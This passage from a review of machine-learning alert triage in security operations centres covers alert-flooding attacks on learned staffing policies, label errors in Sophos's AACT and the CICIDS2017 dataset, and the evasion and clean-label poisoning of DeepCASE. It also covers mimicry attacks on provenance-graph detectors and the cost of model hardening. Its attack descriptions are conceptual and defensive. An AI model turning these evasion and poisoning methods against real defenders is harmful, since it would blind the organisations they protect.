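The first two results surprised the researchers because the policy had never faced an intelligent opponent. They then proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a good defence exists when the attacker has no more extra alerts than the defender has extra inspections. An attacker with a large enough advantage wins. For example, an attacker with 4,800 more alerts than the defender has inspections can send them all within 14 hours and almost certainly bring the queue to at least 4,210 alerts.

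The attacker did not need a larger budget to use smaller batches. The original model had assumed, for simplicity, that extra alerts come in the same blocks of 60 as extra inspections, but real attackers have no reason to follow this rule. When the researchers allowed batches of 30, the attacker could use a few extra alerts to provoke a larger response than those alerts required. In the extreme case, every 30 alerts use up a block of 60 inspections, so 14,400 alerts exhaust the whole reserve. The attacker still has 14,400 alerts left, and the regular staff have almost no capacity to deal with them.

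The surplus inspections do some good, because the extra analysts work through ordinary alerts instead. But the regular staff may then run out of alerts a few hours later, and nobody can save their idle time for the next surge.

Shah and colleagues added the successful attacker to the defender's training, using a simplified form of double oracle that looks for one good policy instead of a mixture. The new policy let the queue grow longer before calling for help. It withstood the attacker with batches of 30 alerts, and further training produced no harmful attack with smaller batches, down to single alerts.

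A much simpler rule held up well, without retraining, against the batches of 30 that defeated the original learned policy. Whenever the queue exceeds 2,233 alerts, the equivalent of a two-hour delay, the rule calls in just enough extra analysts to bring it back to that length. It did worse than the learned policy against the attacker with no daily limit, and the retrained policy kept the queue shorter on average. Still, an operator can read the rule in seconds and see why it works, which is an advantage in a system that people have to trust. A more aggressive rule, which cut the queue to 1,175 alerts each time, ran out of reserve in the same way as the learned policy.

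The dependence on budgets is probably the greater danger, and retraining did not remove it. The attacker's 28,800 alerts amount to about 86 an hour over two weeks. The intruder at NCSA set off 1,101 alerts in three and a half hours, apparently without trying to flood anyone, and tools for deliberate flooding already existed. There is no obvious reason why an attacker would stop at 28,800 or be unable to generate 10% more. A SOC can make flooding harder by merging duplicate alerts and blocking their sources before the alerts reach the queue, but the queue's safety then depends on those filters at least as much as on the learned policy.

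### Known attacks, fixed costs and perfect inspection

Tong and colleagues tested what happens when the defender misjudges the attacker's budget or strategy. They left sensitivity to the other parameters for future work, and some of these are just as uncertain.

The attacker could choose only from the seven attacks on which the defender had trained, so no attack types were held out for testing. In such training, a policy gains little by spending time on alerts that none of the known attacks depend on. In the intrusion experiment, the alert type for attempts to gain a user's privileges had about 44,100 false alerts per half hour, and only two of the seven attacks raised any alerts of that type, four at most. A new attack that raised only a few such alerts would probably escape.

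The losses were also fixed. The researchers took them from a standard severity scale for software flaws, which gave an undetected infiltration of the network a loss of 1.4, the same as an undetected port scan. In practice, an infiltration could cost anything from nothing to the whole business. Such errors matter because the attacker will look for attacks whose losses the defender has underestimated. In the two-type example, suppose the second attack really causes a loss of 9, not 6. The defender still inspects the first type 62.5% of the time, so the attacker uses the second attack and the expected loss is 5.6. With the right figure, the defender could have kept it to 4.7.

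The assumption of perfect inspection may be the least realistic. In the game, an analyst who opens any of an attack's alerts always recognises the attack and stops it. Real analysts make mistakes, and many of these alerts look exactly like false ones. If analysts recognised an attack only 80% of the time, the loss in the two-type example would rise from 3.75 to 5. A defender who allowed for these mistakes could limit the loss to 4.5 by inspecting the first type about 69% of the time.

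Shah and colleagues measured the length of the queue in their simulation because they assumed, reasonably, that analysts under pressure check alerts less carefully or not at all. They did not model missed attacks, so a short queue shows only that analysts had time to check the alerts. The analysts could still have closed an alert raised by a real attack.

### Later tests

Chavali, Gupta and Saxena (2022), in *SAC-AP*, repeated Tong and colleagues' game on the same two datasets with a newer learning algorithm, which rewards a policy for staying unpredictable. The defender's loss fell by 3% to 30%, with smaller reductions when the defender could inspect more alerts. The lower loss suggests that the original algorithm had not found the best defence. However, Chavali and colleagues used the new algorithm for the attacker too, so part of the improvement could come from a weaker attacker. They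 kept the assumptions that attacks are known, losses are fixed and inspections are perfect.

In *Dynamic Alert Prioritization for Real-time Situational Awareness*, Kim and Dán (2025) objected to the doubtful assumption, made by existing learned methods, that investigations are error-free. Their system estimates how far an attacker has got into a network and picks the alerts that would be most informative to investigate, allowing for analysts' mistakes. In simulations it reduced the error of that estimate by up to 50% compared with simpler policies, and it still performed well when analysts made mistakes. But the simulated attacker chooses each step at random, with fixed probabilities, and does not respond to what the defender inspects. The method therefore lacks the strategic attacker that made the earlier work valuable.

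In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, including *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*. They checked for 11 methodological problems and found at least two in every paper, with an average of 5.8. They published only totals, so readers cannot tell which problems they found in the alert game from *Finding Needles*.

Their own experiments are more informative. They trained defenders for a simulated network of 13 computers, and the best possible score was 0. A defender trained against an attacker who heads straight for the most important server scored −19.0 against that attacker and −104.1 against one who tries to take over the whole network on the way. Training against both attackers improved the score against the second to −79.2 but worsened the score against the first to −40.2.

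The order of moves also mattered. A defender trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 when it did so and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Like the batches of 60, the move order was a convention the programmers chose because the simulation needed one, and the learned policy had come to depend on it.

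## 2022 to 2025: models trained on analysts' decisions and what their scores show

The alert games of 2019 and 2020 assumed that analysts always recognise an attack when they open one of its alerts. Classifiers trained on analysts' decisions depend on much the same assumption, because those decisions serve as the correct answers in both training and testing. Pietraszek's ALAC worked this way in 2004. By 2025, Sophos was using such a system, AACT, to close 61% of its SOC's alerts before any analyst saw them.

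### From past decisions to automatic closure

AACT's training label records whether an analyst added an alert to an investigation, which Sophos then sent to the customer. Its features include how often analysts recently investigated similar alerts and how often they eventually labelled them malicious. AACT keeps only the highest rate among the users and machines named in an alert, so one suspicious machine is enough to raise the score. Other features include the number of similar alerts that day, the time since the category last appeared, and how late in a typical attack the reported behaviour occurs.

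AACT can react without retraining because it uses rates rather than particular addresses or usernames. Once analysts start investigating alerts about a machine, later alerts about it score higher within about five minutes. Dismissals have the opposite effect. A mistaken dismissal can therefore lower the scores of the alerts that follow, and an attacker who deliberately provoked such mistakes would be poisoning the system.

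If a customer has had no alerts of a category in the period, there is no rate to calculate, so Turcotte and colleagues set it to zero. A category that analysts have always dismissed also has a rate of zero, which makes new kinds of alert difficult to distinguish from it. The features for time and volume may help the model tell the two apart, but the published error rates do not show how often it succeeds.

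Each of AACT's decision trees is trained to correct the errors of those before it, and together they produce a score between 0 and 1. Turcotte and colleagues trained the model on earlier alerts and tested it on later ones, ten times. Closing every alert that scored below 0.5 would have closed 22% of those that analysts had investigated. A lower threshold closed 34% of all alerts but only 1.5% of the investigated ones. The table compares this result with two others.

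| Test of AACT | Alerts | Source of the labels | Alerts closed | Share of investigated or attack alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos records | 474,034 | analysts' investigations | 34% | 1.5% |
| Public data (AIT) | 2.66 million | records of simulated attacks | 95% | 9.0% |
| Six months of live use | 3.1 million | analysts' checks on a sample | 61% | 1.36% |

The Sophos records originally held 1.2 million alerts, but AACT was already running and had closed most of them. The researchers left these out so that the model would not learn from its own output. The remaining alerts were probably harder to judge, but the test does not show whether any of the alerts AACT had closed were attacks.

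The public data came from eight simulated networks and included no analysts' decisions, so the researchers assumed that analysts labelled every alert correctly after a delay of 1 to 16 minutes. The labels in this test are therefore more trustworthy, but the test cannot show what happens when analysts make mistakes.

Turcotte and colleagues also compared AACT with DeepCASE, an earlier system that groups similar sequences of alerts for analysts to label together. The comparison shows how much a score can depend on how it is calculated. DeepCASE gave no verdict on about 7% of the test alerts, most of them from attacks. Counting these as missed gives DeepCASE a recall of 67%, well below AACT's 91%. Leaving them out, as DeepCASE's designers did, gives 93%. Counting the undecided alerts as missed seems harsh, since DeepCASE passes unfamiliar sequences to analysts.

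In live use, Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise close, much as ALAC did. The error rate of 1.36% comes from these checks. If analysts would have investigated 13% of the live alerts, as they did in the original records, this rate implies about 5,700 wrongly closed alerts in six months. Turcotte and colleagues report less than one per customer per week.

In all but two of these closures, another alert from the same event reached an analyst, because the average investigation contains more than five alerts. In the other two, the attack was lost because of analysts' labelling errors. There may have been more, since a wrongful closure is counted only if a check or a later report reveals it.

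### When the analyst is wrong

In 2013, attackers stole credit card data from customers of the US retailer Target. The company's new malware detector had raised an alert (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022, *99% False Positives*). Analysts in Bangalore escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. If the decision not to act had been used as a training label, a classifier could have learned to close such alerts, and a test using the same labels would have scored each closure as correct.

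Suppose 1,000 alerts come from real attacks, and analysts recognised 900 of them and dismissed the other 100. A model trained on their decisions closes 9 of the 900 and 90 of the 100.

| Truth | Analyst's label | Model's verdict | Alerts | Score in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Investigate | Escalate | 891 | Correct |
| Attack | Investigate | Close | 9 | Missed attack |
| Attack | Benign | Close | 90 | Correct |
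| Attack | Benign | Escalate | 10 | False alarm |

In the test, the model appears to have closed 9 of 900 attack alerts, or 1%, when it actually closed 99 of 1,000, or 9.9%. The ten alerts on which the model was right and the analysts were wrong count against it, so a model that repeated all of the analysts' mistakes would get a better score.

There is little evidence on how often analysts are wrong. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one SOC real alerts from their own centre. They made the right decision in 83% of cases but could rarely justify it correctly. The sample is small, and the figure combines missed attacks with false alarms, so it does not measure how often analysts miss attacks. Still, if analysts elsewhere are wrong nearly as often, their labels are too unreliable to establish an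 error rate as low as 1.36%.

Sophos's live test has the same weakness, because analysts also judged the sampled alerts. AACT's interface shows analysts its score and the main reasons for it. If analysts saw a low score on a sampled alert, it may have influenced their judgement. Turcotte and colleagues point out that customers report most labelling errors, which Sophos can then correct before the next training run. But customers can report a dismissed attack only after noticing it, and attacks that nobody notices stay in the data labelled as benign.

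### What analysts mean by "false positive"

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 staff from seven SOCs. One lead analyst said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives, which gave the paper its title. The interviews suggested that most alerts described as false positives were benign triggers, in which the rule had worked as intended. For example, one rule correctly identified outdated versions of Java, but many companies knowingly kept using them. Some customers also called an alert a false positive because they already knew about the activity.

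Other alerts came from poorly written rules. One company sold a folding table whose name resembled a database command, and every sale triggered an alert for a database attack.

The right response depends on the cause. A SOC can rewrite a bad rule, but a benign trigger stays benign only while the reason for dismissing it still applies. If the company decides to replace its old Java installations, the alert they trigger becomes useful. The label "not investigated" covers both cases and doesn't include the analyst's reason for closing the alert, so a model trained on that label isn't given the reason.

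Analysts often need information from outside an alert to explain it. One team could not explain a surge in unfamiliar network traffic until it learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool. Another investigated heavy traffic from a customer to a different company, then discovered that the customer had just bought that company. AACT's separate rates for each customer can reflect such differences, but only after analysts have worked them out and closed some alerts.

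Analysts' incentives also affect the labels. Some who served outside customers said they forwarded doubtful alerts for fear of seeming incompetent or incurring fines. Other centres judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals. The interviewees came mostly from British and security-sector organisations that the researchers knew, so the study cannot show how common each practice is. But about half of Yang and colleagues' NCSA records were benign triggers, which fits what the interviewees described.

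### Ten common pitfalls

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list wrong labels among ten pitfalls. They reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found at least three of the pitfalls in every paper. The papers covered subjects such as malware and intrusion detection, not alert triage, but the pitfalls in the table also apply to triage. The table's percentages include papers that were only partly affected, except for spurious cues, where the 20% counts only papers that were clearly affected.

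| Pitfall | Papers affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | 90% | Harmless apps come from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores |
| Wrong labels | at least 17% | Labels come from antivirus services that contradict each other |
| Training on the future and other leaks from test data | 73% | A malware detector trains on newer samples than those in its test |
| Spurious cues | 20% | A detector takes a link to Google's store as a sign that an app is harmless |
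| Unsuitable baselines | at least 17% | Researchers compare a complex model only with similar models |
| Unsuitable measures | over 50% | Accuracy barely changes while recall falls sharply |
| Laboratory-only tests | over 50% | All normal traffic stops when a simulated attack begins |

Arp and colleagues then measured how much some of these pitfalls matter. They tested DREBIN, a well-known Android malware detector, on two collections of apps. In the first, the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malware from Chinese stores. In the second, all the apps came from Google's store. Recall was 96% on the first collection and 85% on the second, while accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. The detector had partly learned to recognise the store. A triage model could make a similar mistake if most of the attacks in its training data came from one customer.

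The researchers also tested Kitsune, an intrusion detector made of 13 small neural networks, on a recording of a simulated botnet infection. They compared it with a simple rule that flagged any ten-second period with an unusually high or low number of packets. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless packets, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious traffic and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The rule would probably miss most real intrusions, but it did well here because the simulated infection was so conspicuous. The researchers would not have noticed this without a simple baseline.

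The list remains in use. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading it before designing an experiment.

By these standards, the evaluation of AACT is better than most. Turcotte and colleagues kept the alerts in chronological order, tested the system in live use and included a simple baseline. On the public data, the baseline scored each alert only by how often recent alerts of the same category had come from attacks. When both closed the same number of alerts, the baseline missed 12.4% of the attack alerts and AACT missed 9.0%. Most of AACT's performance on that data could therefore come from each category's recent attack rate.

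Apart from the labels, AACT's main weakness is an inappropriate threat model, another pitfall on the list and one that Arp and colleagues found in more than half of the papers. Turcotte and colleagues consider the risk from adaptive attackers low. They argue, without having tested it, that an attacker would have to keep imitating harmless activity until analysts dismissed it, and would more likely try to avoid raising alerts.

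### Faulty and unsuitable public data

Many studies of alert screening use public recordings of network traffic, such as CICIDS2017, instead of SOC alerts. The attacks in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* also came from CICIDS2017. Most researchers use the dataset's table of flows, in which each row summarises one connection by features such as its duration and number of packets.

Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), found serious errors in how the table was made. The program that produced it treated a connection as finished when only one side had stopped sending, so the last few packets became a separate, meaningless flow. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.

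The labels depended only on addresses and times, so a connection from an attacker to a victim counted as an attack even if it carried no data. After the researchers corrected these problems, one class of web attack shrank from 1,507 flows to 151. The largest attack class came from an outdated tool that closed connections it was supposed to keep open, so the attack could not work.

A classifier trained on the original data had learned some of these errors. It recognised botnet traffic partly by the packets that reset a connection, so it was detecting failed connections. Its F1 score for botnet traffic, which combines precision and recall, was 0.60 on the original data and 0.99 on the corrected data. The overall score was 0.99 on both versions because the large classes dominated it, so researchers who looked only at that score would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

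*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports that the recording also contains packets that appear twice or in the wrong order, and attacks that the dataset's creators carried out but did not label correctly. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) adds that researchers have used different versions of the data, with some leaving out whole classes, so their scores are hard to compare.

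*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists several repaired versions. They are a clear improvement, but *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that even the repaired program divides long connections differently from the tools that real networks use.

Repairs also cannot add attacks that were never recorded. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four detectors on a repaired version of the dataset and set each to a false-positive rate of 1%. All four caught at least 99.9% of the flows from attack families included in training. When Zaro repeated the training with one of the six families left out each time, average detection of the omitted families fell to 76% for the best detector and 23% for the worst. The high scores on familiar attacks were partly due to a random split that put flows from the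 same attack into both training and test data. When Zaro trained on earlier flows and tested on later ones, detection of familiar attacks by one of the neural networks dropped to 96%.

CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, another widely used dataset, have a more basic limitation for triage because they contain network flows, not alerts, and don't record what an analyst decided. Ndichu and colleagues argue that such data can test alert screening only after someone replays the traffic through a detector to produce alerts. The result then also depends on the detector and its settings.

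Both datasets are still in use. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) used them to study intrusion detection, where flows are at least the right kind of input. In triage research, Ndichu and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the 11 core studies on alert filtering used CICIDS2017 or its 2018 successor. They also describe L2DHF, a 2025 system that uses feedback to learn when to leave a decision to an analyst. Its designers simulated this feedback and reported improvements of 13% to 16% on UNSW-NB15 and 60% to 67% on CICIDS2017, so the benefit depended heavily on the dataset.

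Better datasets are becoming available, such as Microsoft's GUIDE, which has 1.6 million alerts from real organisations, with triage labels. Researchers using it would not have to use flows in place of alerts, but its labels still come from people doing triage, so they may contain the same kinds of mistakes as Sophos's.

### Tests in working centres and against adversaries

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 records on alert screening, 87 of them core studies. Only nine of the 87 used real SOC data or took place in an operating centre. Another 65 relied on public benchmarks or on simulations with explicit threat scenarios, and 13 had only limited or synthetic evidence.

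Only six of the nine are peer-reviewed tests of screening systems, and four of those share authors with the survey. The other two are DeepCASE and a method for managing alert queues. AACT would be another example, but it is not counted because the researchers added it after their search closed. The remaining three studies are the NCSA measurement by Yang and colleagues, which did not test a system, and two studies of how analysts used language-model assistants, one of which was Microsoft's evaluation of its own product. Only one of the 87 studies tested its method in more than one environment.

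Tests against an adversary are rare, according to the survey, though it gives no exact number. It found hardly any with an adaptive attacker among studies of alert prioritisation or language-model assistants. One exception elsewhere in the core studies is R-CAID (2024), which traces suspicious events on a computer back to their root causes. When its designers attacked it with full knowledge of the model, its score for separating attacks from normal activity fell from 0.99 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

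## 2022 to 2025: evasion and poisoning of trained triage models

Researchers have published two attempts to mislead DeepCASE, the system that Turcotte and colleagues compared with AACT. Its designers reported one when they presented the system in 2022, and a master's student reported the other in 2025. Both measured how much extra work an attacker can create for analysts. Most evidence on poisoning and mimicry comes from related detectors, and only some of it applies to triage.

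### How DeepCASE reaches a verdict

An alert is often hard to interpret on its own. A self-signed certificate warning may come from a developer's test server, but an infection is more likely if the same computer has just visited a newly registered website and then starts contacting an outside server at regular intervals. *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) therefore evaluates each alert together with up to ten earlier alerts from the same device, going back at most a day.

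DeepCASE uses a neural network called the Context Builder to predict the current alert's type from earlier alerts. The purpose is to identify which earlier alerts are related to the current one. The network gives each earlier alert a weight, known as attention, and the weights add up to 1. If the network gives the alert's actual type a probability below 20%, DeepCASE looks for weights that would have predicted it better. If the probability is still below 20%, DeepCASE sends the alert to an analyst.

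A second component, the Interpreter, adds up the weights for each type of earlier alert and groups similar results into clusters. It measures the distance between two sets of weights $x$ and $y$ as

$$d(x,y)=\sum_i |x_i-y_i|$$

Suppose two alerts of the same type each followed a visit to a new website and a suspicious download. These two events have weights of 0.70 and 0.30 in one sequence and 0.66 and 0.34 in the other. The distance between the sequences is 0.08, below the limit of 0.1, so they match. A cluster needs at least five sequences.

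An analyst then reads about ten sequences from each cluster and gives the whole cluster the highest risk level among them. DeepCASE automatically gives the same label to later alerts that match the cluster. It discards alerts that match a harmless cluster and sends alerts that match no cluster to an analyst.

The researchers simulated this process on 10.5 million alerts that Lastline, a security firm that employed three of them, collected from 20 organisations over five months. In the first month, 94% of two million alerts fell into 1,642 clusters. Reading ten sequences per cluster and every alert outside the clusters would have taken about 127,300 inspections, 94% fewer than reading every alert. In the later months, DeepCASE labelled 87% of alerts without an analyst. Clustering some of the remainder brought the total reduction in inspections to 91%.

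DeepCASE underestimated the risk of only 47 of about 6.1 million automatically labelled alerts, or less than 0.001%. But 89% of those alerts belonged to the lowest risk level, where underestimating is impossible. Among the roughly 35,000 alerts of medium risk or higher, it underestimated 44, which is still a low rate at 0.13%. None of the 12,878 confirmed attack alerts ended up in the lowest level. The labels are a weaker point, because an existing triage system had picked out 2.7 million alerts as likely attacks and the rest counted as lowest risk. If that system had missed an attack, the evaluation would have counted DeepCASE as correct for discarding it.

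Attacks were also fairly common in the Lastline data, at 0.43% of alerts. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, tested DeepCASE on 24.5 million alerts from a working SOC that had seen no incidents in five weeks. They added ten replayed attacks, which raised 616 alerts, and then switched off noisy detection rules in stages. The imbalance between harmless and attack alerts made DeepCASE's verdicts less accurate and its explanations less correct. The researchers had copied some attack alerts from the test data into the training data, so the absolute scores mean little, but the comparison between stages holds. An attacker who raised many harmless alerts might do similar damage, but the study did not test this.

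### Evading DeepCASE

An attacker can change an alert's context by triggering other alerts before it. Van Ede and colleagues simulated this by replacing some or all of the ten earlier alerts with random ones. The share of test alerts that DeepCASE could not place and sent to analysts rose from 20% with no replacements to 36% with five and 98% with all ten. Its accuracy on the alerts it still labelled barely changed. Random noise therefore gave analysts more alerts to review but did not lead to more wrongful closures.

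A real attacker would choose the extra alerts with more care. The researchers worked out that a dangerous alert can pass as harmless only if the same type of alert also occurs in a harmless cluster, which was true of 6.32% of clusters. They added that these clusters often represent one step of an attack, such as regular contact with the attacker's server, and that other steps are harder to disguise.

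The 6.32% is less reassuring than it looks, because most clusters contain nothing an attacker would want to hide. In the first month, 1,115 of the 1,642 clusters held only alerts of the lowest risk. If the 6.32% refers to all 1,642, it is about 104 clusters, which could be up to a fifth of the 527 that held higher-risk alerts.

Stoev (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks against DeepCASE*, replaced the random changes with calculated ones. Van Ede sat on the graduation committee, according to the University of Twente's *Master final project presentation* (2025). Stoev examined which components were open to attack and targeted the Context Builder. The attack adapts a method for fooling image classifiers. The method repeatedly makes whatever small change most increases the model's error, while keeping the total change to the input slight. In its usual form, it requires access to the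 model's internal calculations, so an attacker would need a copy of the Context Builder or a close imitation. An alert cannot change by 1% as the brightness of a pixel can, so on a real network the attacker would have to trigger different or additional alerts.

The attack succeeded 62.82% of the time on HDFS, a collection of system logs from Amazon cloud servers rather than SOC alerts, and 93.83% of the time on another dataset. An attempt counted as a success when the Context Builder made a wrong prediction and an analyst had to step in, so these figures measure extra work for analysts, not alerts wrongly closed. Stoev's abstract mentions no defence.

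Forcing manual review still helps an attacker who wants to flood the analysts. In the Lastline data, an average device sent them a new sequence only once every two and a half days. Van Ede and colleagues expected analysts to notice a sudden surge from one machine, but admitted that a gradual increase would be a problem. Stoev had already demonstrated this flooding attack in the laboratory when Ndichu and colleagues called DeepCASE's vulnerability to injected alerts theoretical. Their description is fair only for wrongful closures.

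### Poisoning with correct labels

Van Ede and colleagues also mention an attack they did not test, in which someone first creates a harmless cluster and later uses it as cover. They point out that a new cluster always goes to an analyst, but this is what the attacker wants.

The attacker starts with harmless activity that raises the same alerts, in the same order, as the planned attack. An analyst investigates, finds nothing wrong and correctly marks the cluster as harmless. From then on DeepCASE discards every sequence that matches, including the attack. The attack matches because DeepCASE compares types of alert (the Lastline data had 291), not the activity behind them, so it treats two downloads the same whatever the files contain.

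A system that learns from rates, such as AACT, could be vulnerable in a similar way. If analysts investigated 10 of the last 20 alerts in a category, the investigation rate is 50%. It falls to 5% after they dismiss another 180 harmless look-alikes. Each dismissal was correct, so checking the labels for mistakes would not reveal the poisoning.

The attacker needs a harmless way to set off the right alerts. This is easy for a rule that flags unfamiliar addresses and harder for one that detects a particular piece of malware, although the flooding programs of 2001 triggered attack signatures with harmless traffic. Repetition is also risky, because an analyst who is tired of the same false alarm may trace its source.

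Random checks on closed alerts help only to a limited extent. If analysts check a random 5% of the alerts that the model closes, an attack that raises one alert has a 5% chance of being checked, and one that raises 20 has a 64% chance that at least one is checked. The analyst must then recognise the attack after weeks of identical alerts that turned out to be harmless.

All this is inference from how the systems work, and neither van Ede and colleagues nor Turcotte and colleagues measured it. *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) did examine training-data poisoning against CAPTAIN, a detector that reads operating-system logs. CAPTAIN finds attacks with cautious fixed rules and learns from normal activity only to reduce false alarms, which makes it harder to poison. This design offers little protection to a triage model, whose whole job is to reduce false alarms.

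### Mimicry of normal activity

The most thorough evasion tests target detectors that learn what normal operating-system logs look like. These detectors turn the logs into a provenance graph, in which each logged action links two things, such as a program and a file it opened, and raise an alert when the graph looks abnormal. Attackers try to evade them through mimicry, which means surrounding an attack with enough ordinary activity for the graph to pass as normal.

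Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) tried this against five such detectors in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*. Their attacker already controls a program on the victim's computer and can read its logs. The attacker adds activity without changing the attack. This works because the detectors cut a large graph into small pieces before analysing it, so they lose the connection between the added activity and the break-in that led to it.

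The best way to add activity depends on the detector. StreamSpot gives every piece equal weight, so a large enough volume of normal pieces hides the attack. Unicorn compares how often each piece occurs, so the attacker matches the normal proportions. ProvDetector examines only the 20 rarest chains of actions, so the attacker can push the attack out of that set by repeating a harmless chain that is even rarer.

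| Detector | Actions added, browser attack | Actions added, DARPA intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 300,000, or 40,000 using the method for Unicorn | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | 9,000 | 10,000 |

These numbers are small relative to the size of the recordings. A normal recording in the browser data averaged 295,000 actions, and the DARPA data, from a professional team's attack on a small network, contained about 4.8 million. All five detectors missed every disguised attack. However, the browser data consists of one attack recorded 100 times, and the DARPA test covers a single intrusion, so this result is weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

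The disguise did not depend on exact knowledge of the detectors' settings or the victim's logs. When the researchers changed a key setting in three of the detectors without adjusting the attack, it still succeeded every time, except in one configuration of ProvDetector, where it succeeded 86% of the time. In a live test, an attacker who could not read the victim's logs used a script to visit popular websites. None of the three detectors raised an alarm, though ProvDetector listed some of those visits among its most unusual activity. The researchers also found a combination of additions that evaded all three at once.

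They then tried a general-purpose reinforcement learning attack, which failed to evade StreamSpot even after seven days of training. Their own method generated a disguise for the same detector in less than two seconds. A tester who had run only the general-purpose attack could easily have concluded that StreamSpot was robust.

The immediate consequence for triage is that a disguised attack may never raise an alert. It is less clear whether the same technique would get an existing alert closed. These detectors raise no alert when activity looks normal enough, while DeepCASE sends anything unfamiliar to an analyst. Goyal and colleagues did not test NoDoze, which uses similar logs to score alerts, but thought adding events would not defeat systems of its type. This fits NoDoze's formula, since extra activity elsewhere does not remove a rare event from the alert's own chain.

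Goyal and colleagues had suggested tracing activity back to its root cause as a defence, and R-CAID took this approach in 2024. *MirGuard* (2025) presents another detector built to withstand manipulated graphs. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports that detection remained stable when its designers ran the mimicry code that Goyal and colleagues had released. But that code targets older detectors, and passing a fixed test is much easier than resisting an attacker who studies the new design. In 2026, Tabiban and co-authors presented Contorter, an attack framework aimed at newer detectors, which resist the earlier mimicry because they take account of the order and meaning of events.

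Attackers can also evade hand-written rules. *Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (2026), a review of intrusion detection on individual computers, cites an analysis of public detection rules that found small changes to a command were enough to evade many of them.

### Hardening the model or designing around it

One response is to harden the model, usually by training it on disguised attacks as well as ordinary ones. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) explains why this can make the model worse at detecting ordinary attacks. Models rely on any pattern that improves their predictions, including patterns that an attacker can fake. Researchers got malware past one commercial antivirus product by adding a sequence of characters that the product's model associated with harmless files. Training a model to ignore such patterns makes it harder to evade, but also removes information that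 helped it recognise ordinary malware.

Hoffman argues that robustness should still be taken seriously because attackers can keep probing until something works. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) later let an attacker do this against language-model triage. A trick that fools one model will often fool others trained for the same task.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most organisations should spend their effort elsewhere. Hardening can multiply the computation needed for training by 100 to 1,000, and the resulting model makes more mistakes every day in order to stop attacks that may never come. Their cost model makes the trade-off explicit. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of its decisions that involve an attack designed to fool it, and $z$ the accuracy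 lost through hardening. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful deception costs $c_a$. They assume that every deception fools the ordinary model and that the hardened one errs on deceptions no more often than on anything else. Leaving out training costs, the two models are equally good when

$$z=\frac{p\,A\,c_a}{(1-p)\,c_n+p\,c_a}$$

Suppose a SOC receives 50,000 alerts a day, its triage model is 99% accurate, and one alert a day comes from an attack designed to fool the model. If all errors are equally harmful, hardening the model is worthwhile only if it adds less than one error a day, and few hardened models would meet that condition. This is the strongest form of Raff and colleagues' argument.

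But they also say that the answer can change when deceptions do far more harm than ordinary errors, as they do in triage. An ordinary error is usually a false alarm that wastes some minutes. If a successful deception does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, the hardened model can make about 970 more errors a day before they outweigh the benefit of hardening. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 false alarms take up 333 hours of work, and a serious breach would probably do more harm than that. If hardening stopped only half of the deceptions, the limit would be about 500 more errors a day. Either number could exceed the alert budget, even if hardening reduces the total harm.

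The calculation also assumes that the extra errors are false alarms. Hoffman worries that some would be missed ordinary attacks. Suppose five alerts a day come from such attacks and hardening lowers recall on them from 99% to 95%. The model then wrongly closes six more alerts a month. That is worthwhile if hardening stops 30 deceptions a month, but not if it stops only one. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how often attackers try to fool triage models, which nobody seems to know. Mahmood, Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Beyond stop signs*, concede that the best-known demonstrations of evasion are largely academic, but object to dismissing the threat for that reason.

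Rules that limit what the model can close avoid some of this uncertainty. A SOC could forbid the model to close the most dangerous categories of alert, or let it close an alert only if every related alert also looks harmless. Suppose an attack raises five alerts and the attacker has an 80% chance of disguising each one. Under the second rule, all five disguises must work, and the chance of that is 33% if they succeed or fail independently. At Sophos, AACT is known to have wrongly closed alerts from real attacks, but other alerts from the same event kept all but two of those attacks from being missed. The protection shrinks if one trick works on all five alerts, and it disappears if the attack raises only one. The rule also helps an attacker who wants to flood the queue, because a single suspicious alert keeps all the related ones there.

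Hoffman also recommends such safeguards, along with using several different systems, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Using different systems may not be enough on its own, since Goyal and colleagues evaded three detectors at once. Montaruli (2025), in *Adversarial challenges and defenses in ml-driven cybersecurity systems*, found that hardening also has limits for detectors of phishing pages and malicious software packages. There are hardly any triage figures to put into the cost model, because studies of alert filters in production seldom report any hardening, as Ndichu and colleagues note.

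## 2025 and 2026: trials of how analysts use AI verdicts

Analysts who check a closed alert may overlook the model's mistake because they have already seen its answer. This would be automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort.

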